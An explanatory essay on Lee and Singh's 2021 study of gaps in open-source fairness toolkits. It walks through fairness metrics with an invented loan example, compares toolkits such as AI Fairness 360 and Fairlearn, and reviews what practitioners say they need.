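# Lee and Singh's 2021 study of gaps in open-source fairness toolkits

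## What fairness toolkits do and what the study asked

A fairness toolkit is software with ready-made measures of how differently a machine learning model treats groups of people, and often with procedures for reducing the differences. Many toolkits are open source, so anyone can download, use and change the code for free. IBM and Microsoft have each published one, and *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) counted 50 such projects on the code-sharing website GitHub. In *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee and Singh (2021) compared six toolkits and asked practitioners (people who build, test or manage machine learning systems in organisations) what they needed but did not get. The paper appeared at CHI, a large academic conference on how people use computers.

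### How a model comes to treat groups unequally

A machine learning model learns from past cases. For example, a bank that wants to automate its loan decisions supplies records of earlier applicants' income, debts and repayment. The model finds patterns that connect income and debts with repayment, and the bank applies them to new applicants.

A model can disadvantage a group even if nobody writes a rule against that group. The textbook chapter *Fairness*, which uses mortgage lending as its running example, traces the problem to several faults in the data. A model that learns from bank employees' past judgements also learns any prejudice in them. The data may contain few records for a group, because the group is small or because banks have long turned its members away, which leaves the model little to learn from. A feature can also be less informative about some people than about most. For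 instance, letters of recommendation are less informative to a university when the referees do not know the local jargon. And when a model keeps learning from the results of its own decisions, an early error can reinforce itself. Police who patrol one neighbourhood more heavily will record more crime there, which then seems to justify the patrols.

Deleting the sensitive attribute (the characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, used to check for unequal treatment) often fails to prevent unequal treatment. The textbook chapter *Classification* explains that a typical dataset holds many features that each correlate slightly with the sensitive attribute. A person's sex is almost impossible to infer from one website visit, but much easier to infer from a whole browsing history. A model without access to the attribute can find the same information spread across the other columns and make essentially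 the same predictions. Deletion also prevents a bank from comparing groups of applicants if it has no other record of who belongs to which group.

### Four metrics and one set of loans

A fairness metric makes this comparison. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced IBM's toolkit, defines a metric as a quantification of unwanted bias in training data or models. The toolkit's first release had more than 71 metrics, but four are enough to show the difficulty. In an invented example, a bank receives 100 applications from each of two groups, and its model decides as follows.

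| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants who would repay | 50 | 30 |
| Approved | 60 | 36 |
| Approved, would repay | 45 | 27 |
| Approved, would not repay | 15 | 9 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 5 | 3 |
| Refused, would not have repaid | 35 | 61 |

*Demographic parity* requires the same approval rate in both groups. The model fails this test because its rates are 0.60 and 0.36, a difference of 0.24 and a ratio of 0.6. A rule of thumb in US employment law says the disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the other group's. The rule doesn't cover lending, but 0.6 is well below that threshold. Demographic parity does not consider whether the decisions were right. *Fairness* gives the example of a bank that would pass by approving the safest 20 percent of white applicants and a random 20 percent of Black applicants.

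*Equal opportunity* requires the model to approve the same share of the people who would repay in each group. It approves 45 of 50 such people in group A and 27 of 30 in group B. Both shares are 0.90, so the model passes.

*Equalised odds* keeps that condition and also requires the model to approve the same share of people in each group who would *not* repay. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) formally defines it as the prediction being independent of the group, given the true outcome. In group A, 15 of the 50 non-repayers get a loan, a rate of 0.30. In group B, 9 of the 70 get one, a rate of 0.13, so the model doesn't satisfy equalised odds.

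*Predictive parity* requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in each group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines it for a tool that predicts reoffending, as requiring that the same share of people labelled high-risk go on to reoffend in each group. In the loan example, 45 of 60 approved applicants repay in group A and 27 of 36 in group B. Both shares are 0.75, so the model passes.

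So the same model's decisions pass two metrics and fail two. A toolkit can further obscure these differences by combining figures. The average odds difference in AI Fairness 360, for example, is the mean of the gap among repayers and the gap among non-repayers. For this bank the gaps are 0 and 0.17, so the toolkit would report about 0.09 (the sign depends on which group comes first). A user who looked only at that figure would see half of the real disparity among non-repayers.

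### Why no model can satisfy them all

It would be natural to blame the model and look for a better one. For any model that makes mistakes, though, the conflict is a matter of arithmetic. Chouldechova links the quantities in a single equation. Write *p* for the share of a group who would repay (the base rate), PPV for the share of approved applicants who repay, TPR for the approval rate among repayers and FPR for the approval rate among non-repayers. Then

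FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A this gives an FPR of 1 × 1/3 × 0.90 = 0.30. For group B it gives 3/7 × 1/3 × 0.90 = 0.13. Only the first term differs, because half of group A would repay but less than a third of group B would. Once the bank has made PPV and TPR equal across the groups, the equation determines each group's FPR, so the bank cannot make FPR equal too unless the base rates are equal or the model makes no errors. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) concludes that equal opportunity and predictive parity can both hold when base rates differ, but only with a gap in FPR, and that practitioners should consider that gap before they aim for both.

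Suppose the bank closes the gap anyway by raising approvals among group B's non-repayers from 9 to 21 of 70, or 0.30, the same rate as in group A. Equalised odds now holds. Group B's approval rate rises to 0.48, exactly four-fifths of group A's, which also satisfies the rule of thumb. Predictive parity no longer holds, because only 27 of the 48 approved applicants in group B will repay (0.56). The model looks fairer by two measures, but twelve more people in group B have a loan on which they will default, and the bank cannot determine from any metric whether it has helped them.

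The best-known real dispute has the same structure. It concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County and found support for both claims. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, and with that difference the tool could not have satisfied predictive parity and also had equal error rates for both groups.

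A toolkit can list metrics but cannot choose one for the user, because the right choice depends on things outside the data, such as who each kind of error harms, what the law requires, and why the groups differ. Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. Someone who thinks group B repays less often because of past exclusion from credit may want the bank to offset that history, while someone else will want it to judge only present risk. Bellamy and colleagues write of their own toolkit that "there is no one best metric relevant for all contexts" and that the choice takes subject expertise and a worldview.

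Unlike a real bank's records, the invented bank's table also includes what refused applicants would have done. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, point out that a bank cannot know whether a loan it denied would have been repaid. Without the last two rows of the table, the bank could still compute demographic parity and, after a few years, predictive parity. It could not compute equal opportunity or equalised odds without assuming something about the 104 people it turned away. The simplest assumption is that they would all have defaulted. But then every repayer is someone the bank approved, so equal opportunity is a perfect 1.00 in both groups whatever the model does. Lee and colleagues warn against this assumption and argue that it does most harm to marginalised groups, about whom the bank tends to have the least data.

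### Changing the data, the training or the output

Many toolkits measure unfairness and also include mitigation algorithms, which reduce it. Bellamy and colleagues sort these algorithms by the point at which they act. *OxonFair* (2024), a paper on a later toolkit, lists examples of each kind from AI Fairness 360.

Pre-processing algorithms alter the data before a model is trained. Reweighing is a simple example. Of the bank's 200 applicants, 80 would repay, or 40 percent. If each repayer in group B counts as 1.33 people and each repayer in group A as 0.8, with matching adjustments for the non-repayers, the weighted repayment rate becomes 40 percent in both groups, so the model trains on data in which repayment is no longer correlated with group.

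In-processing algorithms change what the model optimises during training. Ordinary training minimises prediction errors. A method such as the prejudice remover adds a penalty for dependence on the sensitive attribute, which reduces that dependence but also some of the model's accuracy. Adversarial debiasing has a similar aim but uses a second model, which is trained to predict each person's group from the first model's output. Training adjusts the first model until those predictions fail.

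Post-processing changes a trained model's decisions without changing the model itself, for example by setting a different approval threshold for each group. Bellamy and colleagues note that this is easy to apply to an existing model because it needs no retraining, which matters to a firm that bought its model. But to apply separate thresholds, a bank must know each applicant's group and use it in the decision. According to *Fairness*, using a customer's sex to decide on a mortgage breaks US anti-discrimination law, so a US lender may be unable to use a technique that works on a test dataset.

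Someone still has to choose which metric the algorithm should equalise before using it. Reweighing, for example, pushes towards demographic parity, so a bank that applied it to the loans above would move away from a model that already satisfied the other two criteria. *OxonFair* warns that a toolkit can lend false confidence to a flawed method when nobody has really made this choice.

### The study

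How useful toolkits are in practice therefore depends heavily on who uses them and in what setting. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) had already argued in *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* that designers of such tools should start from real-world needs. Lee and Singh examined whether existing open-source toolkits met those needs.

Michelle Seng Ah Lee was then a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, and Jatinder Singh was one of her two supervisors. The insurer Aviva funded her doctorate and, according to her Cambridge page, she also worked part-time at the professional services firm Deloitte, designing AI ethics frameworks for financial companies. She therefore knew the commercial setting firsthand, and she came to the study with a view on fairness. In *Understanding 'fairness' in machine learning algorithms*, a University of Cambridge profile from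 those years, she used the COMPAS dispute to argue that fairness involves value judgements, and said that managers should see the trade-offs and choose between them. Her 2022 thesis, *Context-conscious fairness throughout the machine learning lifecycle*, calls many definitions of fairness "mathematically incompatible and morally irreconcilable". These views are relevant to the study's finding that toolkits fit particular contexts poorly, because they gave Lee reason to expect it.

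Lee (2021), in *Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, a talk she gave in Cambridge that March, stated the study's question: how do existing toolkits differ in approach and capability, and are they fit for purpose in commercial settings? Thirunahari, in *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, a set of student slides on the paper, describes the study's four parts. Lee and Singh first held an exploratory focus group to identify well-known toolkits and gather first impressions. They then compared the features of six toolkits. Next, they interviewed practitioners who had dealt with fairness problems to learn what an ideal toolkit would offer and how close the six came. Finally, they used an anonymous survey to check the findings with more people and explore some in more depth.

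Part of the groundwork came from a one-day event at DataKind UK, a charity that provides data science to other charities. Lee writes in *The Practitioner's Guide to Data Ethics* that she led a group there that assessed six fairness tools, and that she used the lessons in the paper. The organisers recruited through the charity's mailing list and invited some people already active in algorithmic ethics, because participants who knew the debates could get through the tools in a day. These participants probably cared more about fairness than the average data scientist does. None of the study's four parts followed practitioners using a toolkit on their own tasks, and a year later *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) still found little research on how they do so.

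## What inspection of the toolkits shows

Lee and Singh compared six toolkits, including IBM's AI Fairness 360, Microsoft's Fairlearn and Google's What-If Tool. According to Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, the comparison covered each toolkit's metrics, mitigation algorithms, supported models, usability and intended audience.

According to *OxonFair*, Lee and Singh found Fairlearn one of the easiest toolkits to use and AI Fairness 360 the hardest. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* reports that they also found both among the most useful and best documented. These findings are compatible, because a toolkit can be useful and well documented but still take a long time to learn.

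Thirunahari credits the comparison with applying the same criteria to all six toolkits, but notes that choosing them by popularity can bias the selection and that Lee and Singh did not test how the toolkits perform on data. A bank can therefore learn from the comparison that a toolkit includes reweighing, for example, but not how well reweighing would work on its loans.

### What the main toolkits offer

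AI Fairness 360 has the widest range. Bellamy and colleagues wanted to combine metrics, explanations of the metrics and mitigation algorithms in one package, because many earlier libraries could only detect bias. By the count in *The Right Tool for the Job* (2022), it had 10 mitigation algorithms alongside its 70-odd metrics. Some of the metrics are closely related. For instance, the difference between two groups' approval rates and the ratio of those rates are separate metrics, though both are calculated from the same two numbers. In some cases, users must convert their data into the toolkit's own format for yes-or-no outcomes before selecting the sensitive attributes.

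Fairlearn has a narrower range and stays close to scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning. Its mitigation algorithms use the same two commands as scikit-learn, one to train a model and another to produce predictions. *Harnessing value from data science in business* (2021) describes one of Fairlearn's methods, which turns the search for a fair model into a series of ordinary training runs. In the loan example, the method would train a model and compare approval rates. If the model approved too few people in group B, the method would penalize each refusal in that group more heavily and train again, until the gap was small enough. The bank could keep its usual type of model, since only the penalties for its mistakes change.

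Fairlearn's developers avoid the word "bias" and speak instead of harms to groups of people. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* names the two kinds they focus on: allocation harms, such as an undeserved loan refusal, and quality-of-service harms, such as speech recognition that makes more errors with some accents. Microsoft Research started Fairlearn, and a community of volunteers and other contributors now maintains it.

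The What-If Tool shows a model's behaviour on screen. It handles models that sort cases into two or more classes and models that predict a number. Users can move the approval threshold and see the effect on different fairness criteria. They can also compare a refused applicant with the most similar applicant whom the model approved. If the two differ only slightly in income, the comparison shows roughly where the model's cutoff is. A difference mainly in sex is a reason to investigate the model further.

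Users can also edit an applicant's details and see whether the prediction changes. Changing only the applicant's sex is a weak test, though, because the columns correlated with sex stay the same.

Aequitas, a toolkit from the University of Chicago, began as an auditing tool that measured unfairness without reducing it. In *Aequitas* (2018), Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues name policymakers among the toolkit's intended users, alongside data scientists and researchers, and it has a website where people can upload data without writing code. *Aequitas Flow* (2024) extends the toolkit into a framework for running whole experiments on fair models, and cites Lee and Singh's work on the gaps in existing tools as part of the motivation. A feature comparison from 2021 is therefore a poor guide to what Aequitas can do now.

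Some gaps appear only when the toolkits are compared. RBC Borealis, a Canadian bank's research lab, concludes in *Industry analysis AI fairness toolkits landscape* that none of the leading toolkits quite suits a working developer who is new to fairness. The toolkits built for mitigation require prior expertise, and those meant for learning and exploration have no mitigation options. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) finds that AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and Aequitas each come with only a few illustrative datasets. A newcomer can follow the examples but gets little help in judging whether a method that worked on them will suit different data.

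### Checking tools against a list of requirements

An inspection's findings depend on its criteria. In *Users' Needs in Interactive Bias Auditing Tools*, Lenders and Calders (2023) object that some items in an earlier checklist, such as "can detect bias", are too vague to give a developer much to act on. They reviewed interview studies with practitioners and auditors and drew up a more specific list. Their shorter paper, *Functional Requirements for Interactive Bias-Audit Tools*, presents such a list as a rubric, with criteria including whether a tool reports confidence intervals, puts similar subgroups together and suggests subgroups the user might have overlooked.

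Lee and Singh then checked six tools that have a graphical interface and require no programming. This requirement excluded AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, which they class as Python libraries. Fairlearn offered an interactive dashboard in 2021, but the project later discontinued it. They ran most of the tools on the Adult Income dataset, a standard test in which a model predicts whether a person has a high income.

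The web version of Aequitas shows how much a result can depend on the choice of metric. Its "fairness tree" is a flowchart that leads users to one of six metrics by asking questions such as whether the decision punishes or helps people. One of these metrics, equal parity, requires the model to select the same *number* of people from each group. On the Adult data, the model failed this test for both sex and race. It predicted a high income for 0.63 times as many women as men, and for 0.01 times as many American Indians as white people. The second figure is weak evidence about the model, because a group that makes up about 1 percent of a dataset could hardly pass whatever the model did. The flowchart also offers proportional parity, which takes group size into account, but users have to know to choose it.

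FairVis is for finding bias against people who belong to two or more disadvantaged groups. A user can select sex and race, for example, and the tool compares every combination. On the Adult data, the model wrongly predicted a low income more often for Black women than for women as a whole or for Black people as a whole. The data included 1,555 Black women, so the subgroup was not tiny. An auditor who checked sex and race separately would have underestimated the problem.

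DiscriLens searches for subgroups automatically. It compares people who are alike in relevant respects, such as education and working hours, and flags subgroups in which men and women get different predictions. In Lenders and Calders' example, it flagged a subgroup of 11 people with very high levels of education and very long working hours. The model predicted a high income for four of the six men and none of the five women.

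This apparent evidence of discrimination could be due to chance. If four positive predictions fell at random among these 11 people, all four would go to men about 5 percent of the time (15 of 330 possible combinations), so a search through dozens of such subgroups would probably find a gap like this. DiscriLens does show how significant each gap is, and Lenders and Calders say auditors need to be able to separate systematic discrimination from random mistakes.

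The tools most often fell short in detecting complex bias, such as bias against combinations of groups, and in helping users understand the causes of bias. The second weakness matters more for a bank that wants to fix its model. If group B has a low approval rate because the bank holds few records for it, the bank should collect more data, but if past loan officers were prejudiced, more of the same data would make the bias worse.

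Some of the six toolkits were research prototypes. FairSight, for example, works only with one dataset of German loan applicants. Its features show what is technically possible, but a company couldn't use it to audit its own model.

### The kind of work the toolkits assume

Judging toolkits by a feature checklist assumes that more features make a toolkit better. Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) questioned this assumption in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*. They pointed out that earlier reviews, including Lee and Singh's, had mostly looked at usability and functions. Instead, they read 27 AI ethics toolkits to see what the toolkits' makers thought ethical work consists of and who should do it.

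*Seeing Like a Toolkit* found that the toolkits it examined mostly present ethics as technical work for individual technical practitioners. Its sample extended beyond fairness software. According to a summary of the paper, the sample included a checklist for developers, worksheets for designers and civil society organisations, and a guide for company leadership. One toolkit came from a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington. The finding therefore describes a general tendency with exceptions, and a close reading of any single fairness toolkit would reveal more about that toolkit.

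In the loan example, a data scientist can use AI Fairness 360 to equalise error rates between the two groups, but usually has no authority to decide that the bank should accept more defaults in return. That decision may involve the lending department, lawyers and senior managers, and arguably customers. A toolkit designed only for data scientists does not help them bring those people together or decide what to do if a manager refuses to act on the results.

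*The ethico-politics of design toolkits* goes further, arguing that most toolkits have a reductionist view of ethics and that this limits how much change they can bring about. It draws on existing reviews of toolkits, so it adds more interpretation than new evidence. The claim that a narrow view of ethics limits change is also open to challenge, because documentation shows what its writers had in mind but not what its readers do. A data scientist might take a chart from a narrowly technical toolkit into a meeting and start the discussion that the toolkit's makers left out. Toolkit makers also differ in their views. Fairlearn's stated aim, as quoted in *OxonFair*, is to help practitioners "make trade-offs appropriate to their scenario", which at least acknowledges that somebody must make a judgement.

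### How many toolkits are still maintained

Fairness toolkits depend on libraries such as scikit-learn and may stop working if no one updates them when those libraries change. Two studies from 2025 examined this upkeep on GitHub.

Mim and colleagues started with ten tools from earlier work, searched GitHub for phrases such as "AI fairness" and "bias mitigation", and ended up with 62 tools. They counted a tool as active if anyone had changed its code within the past year. Only 32 percent were active as of 2024. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) gives the count as 20 of the 62.

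The paper's summary also gives a figure of 50 percent for tools that both detect and mitigate bias. This is a share of the active tools only, and amounts to about ten tools. Of all 62 tools, the paper classes 30 as only detecting bias and 32, or 52 percent, as also mitigating it. This split is approximate, because the second group seems to include at least one tool that mitigates bias without measuring it.

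*What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* used a stricter test, counting a project as active only if its code had changed within the past six months. It classed 32.2 percent of projects as active, 62.7 percent as inactive and 5.1 percent as archived. The abstract gives the number of projects as 50 and the main text gives it as 61 or 62, but the percentages fit a total of 59. This discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion that about two-thirds of the projects had stalled. The result closely matches the other study's, but this is weak confirmation because the two papers share authors and used much the same collection of tools.

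Fifty-three percent of the projects became inactive within three years. Active projects had on average about 14 more contributors than inactive ones, and those from industry generally attracted the most proposed code changes. A project that depends on one or two people may stop when they change jobs or finish a doctorate. But inactivity isn't always a fault, since an ethics checklist can remain useful for years without changes. A package of algorithms that relies on five other libraries probably needs updates to stay useful that long.

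AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn were among the active projects in the study, whose data end in 2024. People had copied AI Fairness 360's code on GitHub 838 times and Fairlearn's 418 times. Making a copy is often a first step towards modifying a project or contributing to it. Both projects kept gaining stars, which GitHub users award to projects they like or want to find again. The What-If Tool had an early burst of stars, followed by a gradual decline.

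Part of the attention had moved to language models. Activity surged in both LangTest, which tests such models, and Microsoft's SafeNLP between 2023 and 2024, after the release of ChatGPT. In Mim and colleagues' collection, 52 of the 62 tools supported models that sort cases into classes, but only 10 supported language models or other language processing. The older metrics are hard to apply to language models. Equal opportunity, for example, requires a decision about each person and a record of what the right decision would have been. A bank that uses a language model to write replies to customers has neither until someone defines what counts as a worse reply and labels many replies.

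Mim and colleagues worked mainly from documentation and research papers, so they could have missed undocumented functions. They also took only the top ten search results for each phrase, which favours prominent projects. Less visible tools may be abandoned even more often.

Stars and copies are a poor measure of use. *OxonFair* reports that AI Fairness 360 had about 2,400 stars and Fairlearn about 1,900 by June 2024. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) searched public code for actual use and collected examples of 13 fairness libraries from 204 projects. The number of users could be far higher, because banks and insurers rarely publish the code behind their decisions. Even a complete count would not show whether those users chose a suitable metric or whether any applicant got a fairer decision as a result.

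## What practitioners say they need

Before Lee and Singh's study, Holstein and colleagues asked practitioners about fairness through 35 interviews and a survey of 267 people. They found that researchers and product teams were often working on different problems.

### Where research and product teams differed

Holstein and colleagues first spoke to six product managers for half an hour each, then interviewed 29 people from 19 teams for 40 to 60 minutes each. They recruited participants by approaching teams whose products had received press coverage for unfair behaviour, emailing contacts at more than 30 companies and asking everyone to pass the invitation on. Contacts often declined, some because they feared their company's name would leak to the press. The interviewers went through each stage of a team's work and asked people to recall a difficult moment, then to imagine what they would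 have asked an all-knowing oracle. This encouraged people to describe needs they thought had no solution.

Of the 287 people who started the survey, the researchers analysed responses from the 267 who completed at least one section after the background questions. Respondents saw only the questions that applied to them, so some percentages describe few people. For example, 73 percent of those whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem had collected more training data, but only 21 percent of the sample were on such teams, so the 73 percent is about 41 people.

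Most interviewees said their teams looked to the training data first, while researchers had mostly treated the data as fixed and worked on algorithms to correct the model.

Practitioners also said they needed access to sensitive attributes. Most auditing methods require each person's sex or ethnicity, but many teams had this information only for a region or a school, or not at all. One team working on automated hiring built a tool to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and IP addresses, but found it unreliable and decided not to use it. Of the respondents asked, 70 percent said tools for auditing without individual-level data would be at least very useful.

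The third mismatch concerned the kind of harm. Researchers had concentrated on decisions such as hiring, where a metric can compare outcomes between groups. Teams that worked on web search, chatbots or image captions also worried about stereotypes. One team's captioning system kept labelling female doctors as nurses. A metric could have detected the pattern, but a mitigation algorithm wouldn't have produced the team's solution, which was to replace both labels with "healthcare professional".

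### What Lee and Singh's evidence consists of

Lee and Singh used their focus group, interviews and survey to examine whether the toolkits met such needs. They summarised the results in a second paper from 2021, *Risk Identification Questionnaire for Detecting Unintended Bias in the Machine Learning Development*. They reported that practitioners found the toolkits difficult to understand, hard to adapt to their own use and processes, limited in their coverage of the development pipeline, and unclear about mitigation. The summary omits sample sizes, drop-out figures and the number of people who made each complaint, so it shows that some practitioners had these problems but not which were most common.

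Lee and Singh divide the problems into eight gaps in three groups, which are user-friendliness, toolkit features and contextualisation (fitting an assessment to a particular use). Holstein and colleagues' figures help show how widespread some of the underlying needs were, though they come from an earlier, different sample.

### User-friendliness

The first gap is a steep learning curve, with little guidance on choosing a metric. Holstein and colleagues observe that practitioners in industry tend to know machine learning well but are new to fairness. A data scientist at the bank in the loan example might train a model in an afternoon, then need days to understand why it passes equal opportunity but fails equalised odds. Many employers would not reward that time. Only 21 percent of Holstein and colleagues' respondents said their team prioritised fairness a lot or a great deal, and 36 percent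 said their team did not prioritise it at all.

Choosing a metric is difficult even for people who look for help. Several interviewees' teams had searched the research literature but often found nothing that readily fitted their product. Of the about 70 people surveyed on fairness metrics, only 23 percent said it was very accurate that their team had any.

The second gap covers two opposite complaints. Practitioners say that toolkits give too much information and also that they oversimplify complex results. Suppose the bank checks four metrics for every combination of two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands. It gets 160 figures, and some will look alarming by chance. A single average is easier to read but can hide a disparity, as the average odds difference did in the loan example. A toolkit could show a summary first and the details on request, though its developers would still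 have to decide which figure to put in the summary.

Third, non-technical colleagues need the results explained in plain terms. A lending manager may not know how to interpret a false positive rate difference of 0.17. It is clearer to say that the bank lends to 30 of every 100 people in group A who would not repay, and to 13 of every 100 in group B. Examples can also help. A manager of a translation system told Holstein and colleagues that a hundred examples of the same failure would make it much easier to convince coworkers that the problem was real and to get it solved.

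The last gap in this group is that suitable toolkits are hard to find. Mim divides open-source fairness tools into analysis tools and guidance tools, such as ethics checklists. Someone who needs to calculate error rates and searches for "AI fairness" has to pick out the analysis tools, then check which projects still have a maintainer.

### Features

Most toolkit functions need a finished dataset or a trained model, but many of the decisions that affect fairness come earlier. An engineer who worked on automated essay scoring told Holstein and colleagues that, to score African American students fairly, the model needed examples of high-scoring essays by these students, which were rare in the data. The engineer wanted to know which schools to collect essays from before the company paid people to score them. Reweighing could make the few existing examples count for more, but it couldn't add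 the variety that new essays would.

The toolkits also offer little support after a model is deployed. Fifty-one percent of respondents said it was at least "very accurate" that their teams often discovered serious problems only after deployment, despite user studies. Some toolkits can track metrics over time, as Lee and Singh acknowledge, but someone must first choose the right groups and errors to track.

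The other gap in features is limited information on mitigation. AI Fairness 360 alone has ten mitigation algorithms, but a team can't tell from a list of algorithms whether one is the right response. Lee and Singh argue that fairness metrics can show how a model is unfair but not why, which makes it hard to choose a remedy. Some remedies involve people rather than software, such as training the staff who label the data.

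Practitioners interviewed by Holstein and colleagues disagreed about where to start. One developer of image captioning called collecting more data a last resort because of the cost, while a product manager on a different captioning team treated it as the default. Teams also had trouble estimating how much data would be enough, and a wrong guess could cause long delays because each test took two weeks.

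Fixes can also have side effects. A web search team tried to change the results for "CEO", which were mostly pictures of white men, and learned from user studies that many people thought it unethical for the company to manipulate results. An algorithm that equalises error rates would not have predicted this reaction. In the survey, 71 percent said tools for anticipating such effects on users would be at least very useful.

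### Contextualisation

The remaining gaps concern how well a toolkit fits the setting where people use it. One is limited adaptability to a particular use. A technical director told Holstein and colleagues that people usually start with ethnicity and gender, but that the relevant groups depend on the problem. For automated writing evaluation, the important division may be between native and non-native speakers. A toolkit may well accept native language as a sensitive attribute if the data contain it, but it is harder to realise that native language matters and to obtain the information. Of the respondents asked, 62 percent wanted help identifying relevant groups.

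Interviewees wanted more automated checks, but often doubted that anyone could fully automate a fairness audit in their field. Even teams working on similar products had found that the details of each problem made a general test difficult. A specialised toolkit for lending might therefore help the bank more than another general one, but it would do little for a chatbot company.

The other gap is that toolkits are hard to integrate into an existing model pipeline. Converting data into AI Fairness 360's format adds work, and Fairlearn's scikit-learn commands save work only for teams whose models are compatible. A bank may also keep sensitive attributes out of its lending system. To run a toolkit every month, it would have to match loan decisions with those attributes elsewhere, control access to the results and assign someone to respond to them. One of Holstein and colleagues' interviewees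 said that developers had a kind of checklist for accuracy but not for fairness, and wanted fairness to become part of the normal workflow.

### The remedies Lee and Singh proposed

In a passage that Thirunahari quotes, Lee and Singh write that a good toolkit could encourage practitioners to consider unfair outcomes, while a poorly designed one "could engender false confidence in flawed algorithms". For instance, a bank manager might stop checking for unfairness after seeing a perfect equal opportunity score, even if the score was perfect only because it assumed that every refused applicant would have defaulted.

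In the questionnaire paper, Lee and Singh recommend that organisations look for sources of bias before calculating metrics, and that they supplement mitigation algorithms with practical guidance on non-technical remedies. They also want companies to make both part of ordinary risk management. To show how, they matched existing fairness methods to the steps in ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk. They placed toolkits mainly under risk analysis, where an organisation measures a risk it already knows about. For the preceding step, risk identification, they found frameworks that classified types of bias but no practical method for finding bias.

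Lee and Singh's questionnaire is meant to fill a gap left by the toolkits. It begins with a background section, followed by six sections that cover a model's development from design to deployment, each linked to one type of bias. A developer answers questions such as whether human judgement affects any recorded feature, or whether any group of interest has too few records. A "yes" indicates a risk to investigate. Lee and Singh distinguish the questionnaire from a checklist, which works best as a short, unambiguous reminder of known steps. They think bias is too contested and too dependent on context for a checklist.

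They tried the questionnaire with the developer of a model that predicts insurance fraud. The developer identified several problems that a toolkit would be unlikely to find in the finished dataset:

- Claim handlers enter most of the data, so a misunderstanding with a claimant who speaks little English could lead to poorer records.
- The company labels every claim it has not investigated as honest, although it assumes that it misses a significant share of fraud.
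- Human investigators check the claims that the model flags, and their findings feed back into it, which could reinforce any prejudice they have.

The second problem would undermine most of the metrics in a toolkit, because error rates are measured against those labels as if they were correct. Proven fraud also rarely exceeds 2 percent of claims. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 claims, 2 percent would be 200 cases. A group that made 5 percent of the claims might account for ten of those cases, so one missed case would change the model's detection rate for that group by ten percentage points.

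Lee and Singh suggested responses including retraining staff, hiring people who speak other languages and building separate models for different types of fraud. They also charted seven hypothetical models by the value of the fraud each caught and its false positive rate for minority religious groups. Two models caught similar amounts of fraud, but one had a false positive rate of 35 percent and the other 30 percent. A manager could choose between them without knowing any fairness metrics by name, so the chart is a plausible answer to the translation gap.

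The case is limited evidence because one developer answered the questions about one model, and Lee and Singh wrote the suggested responses themselves. It shows that the questionnaire can bring out concerns that a metric would miss, but not whether the insurer changed anything or any claimant got fairer treatment.

Lee and Singh also surveyed practitioners anonymously, recruiting them through direct contacts and online advertising. In a conference poster, *Risk identification questionnaire for unintended bias in machine learning development lifecycle*, they report that 86 percent agreed that the questionnaire can "proactively diagnose unexpected issues". The poster does not give the number of respondents, and agreeing with a favourable statement is much easier than completing a seven-part questionnaire before every launch. According to the full paper, the questionnaire is most helpful where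 it is easy to integrate into existing processes, the same condition practitioners had set for toolkits.

Lee's 2022 thesis, *Context-conscious fairness throughout the machine learning lifecycle*, extends the approach to the whole life of a model. It proposes that organisations first define fairness by examining the ethical and practical trade-offs, then identify and measure risks of bias, choose a remedy according to the source of the unfairness, and keep monitoring as the data and assumptions change. Before using a toolkit, the bank would decide how many extra defaults it would accept. The thesis's stated main contribution is methodological. It responds to the gaps in pipeline coverage and mitigation advice, but it requires more work from organisations, many of which already gave fairness little time.

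### How far to trust stated needs

All of this evidence comes from what practitioners said, and the participants were not typical. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that their recruitment may have favoured people unusually motivated to address fairness, and Lee and Singh's interviewees had all dealt with fairness problems before. The complaint about the learning curve is still fairly reliable, because if experienced and motivated people find toolkits hard to learn, newcomers probably find them harder. The demand for better tools is less certain, because a team that has never considered fairness may need a reason to start more than it needs a new toolkit.

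The survey answers are also little help to a company deciding which one tool to fund. Holstein and colleagues report the share of respondents who would find each of 14 kinds of support at least very useful, and every figure falls between 52 and 71 percent. Such similar scores are hard to rank, especially as different questions went to different subsets of people. Respondents also did not have to choose between the options or give up any time or money for them.

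Claims about current practice are hard to interpret too. Among respondents whose teams had some control over data collection, 58 percent said they already considered fairness at that stage, which could mean anything from mentioning it in a meeting to redesigning a dataset. Anonymity makes people more willing to admit that they do nothing, but it also prevents researchers from checking their answers.

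Interviews and surveys miss some problems because people can only report difficulties they have noticed. A data scientist can describe in detail why they gave up on a confusing toolkit, but will not report choosing an unsuitable metric if the result reassured them.

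## What practitioners do with a toolkit in hand

Researchers can catch mistakes that people do not notice themselves by watching them do a task. *Towards Fairness in Practice* (Richardson, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2021), presented at the same conference as Lee and Singh's study, reports a limited version of this method. Twenty practitioners made critical decisions in a simulated scenario with the help of fairness toolkits. The researchers had prepared the toolkits' results in advance, so participants only interpreted them.

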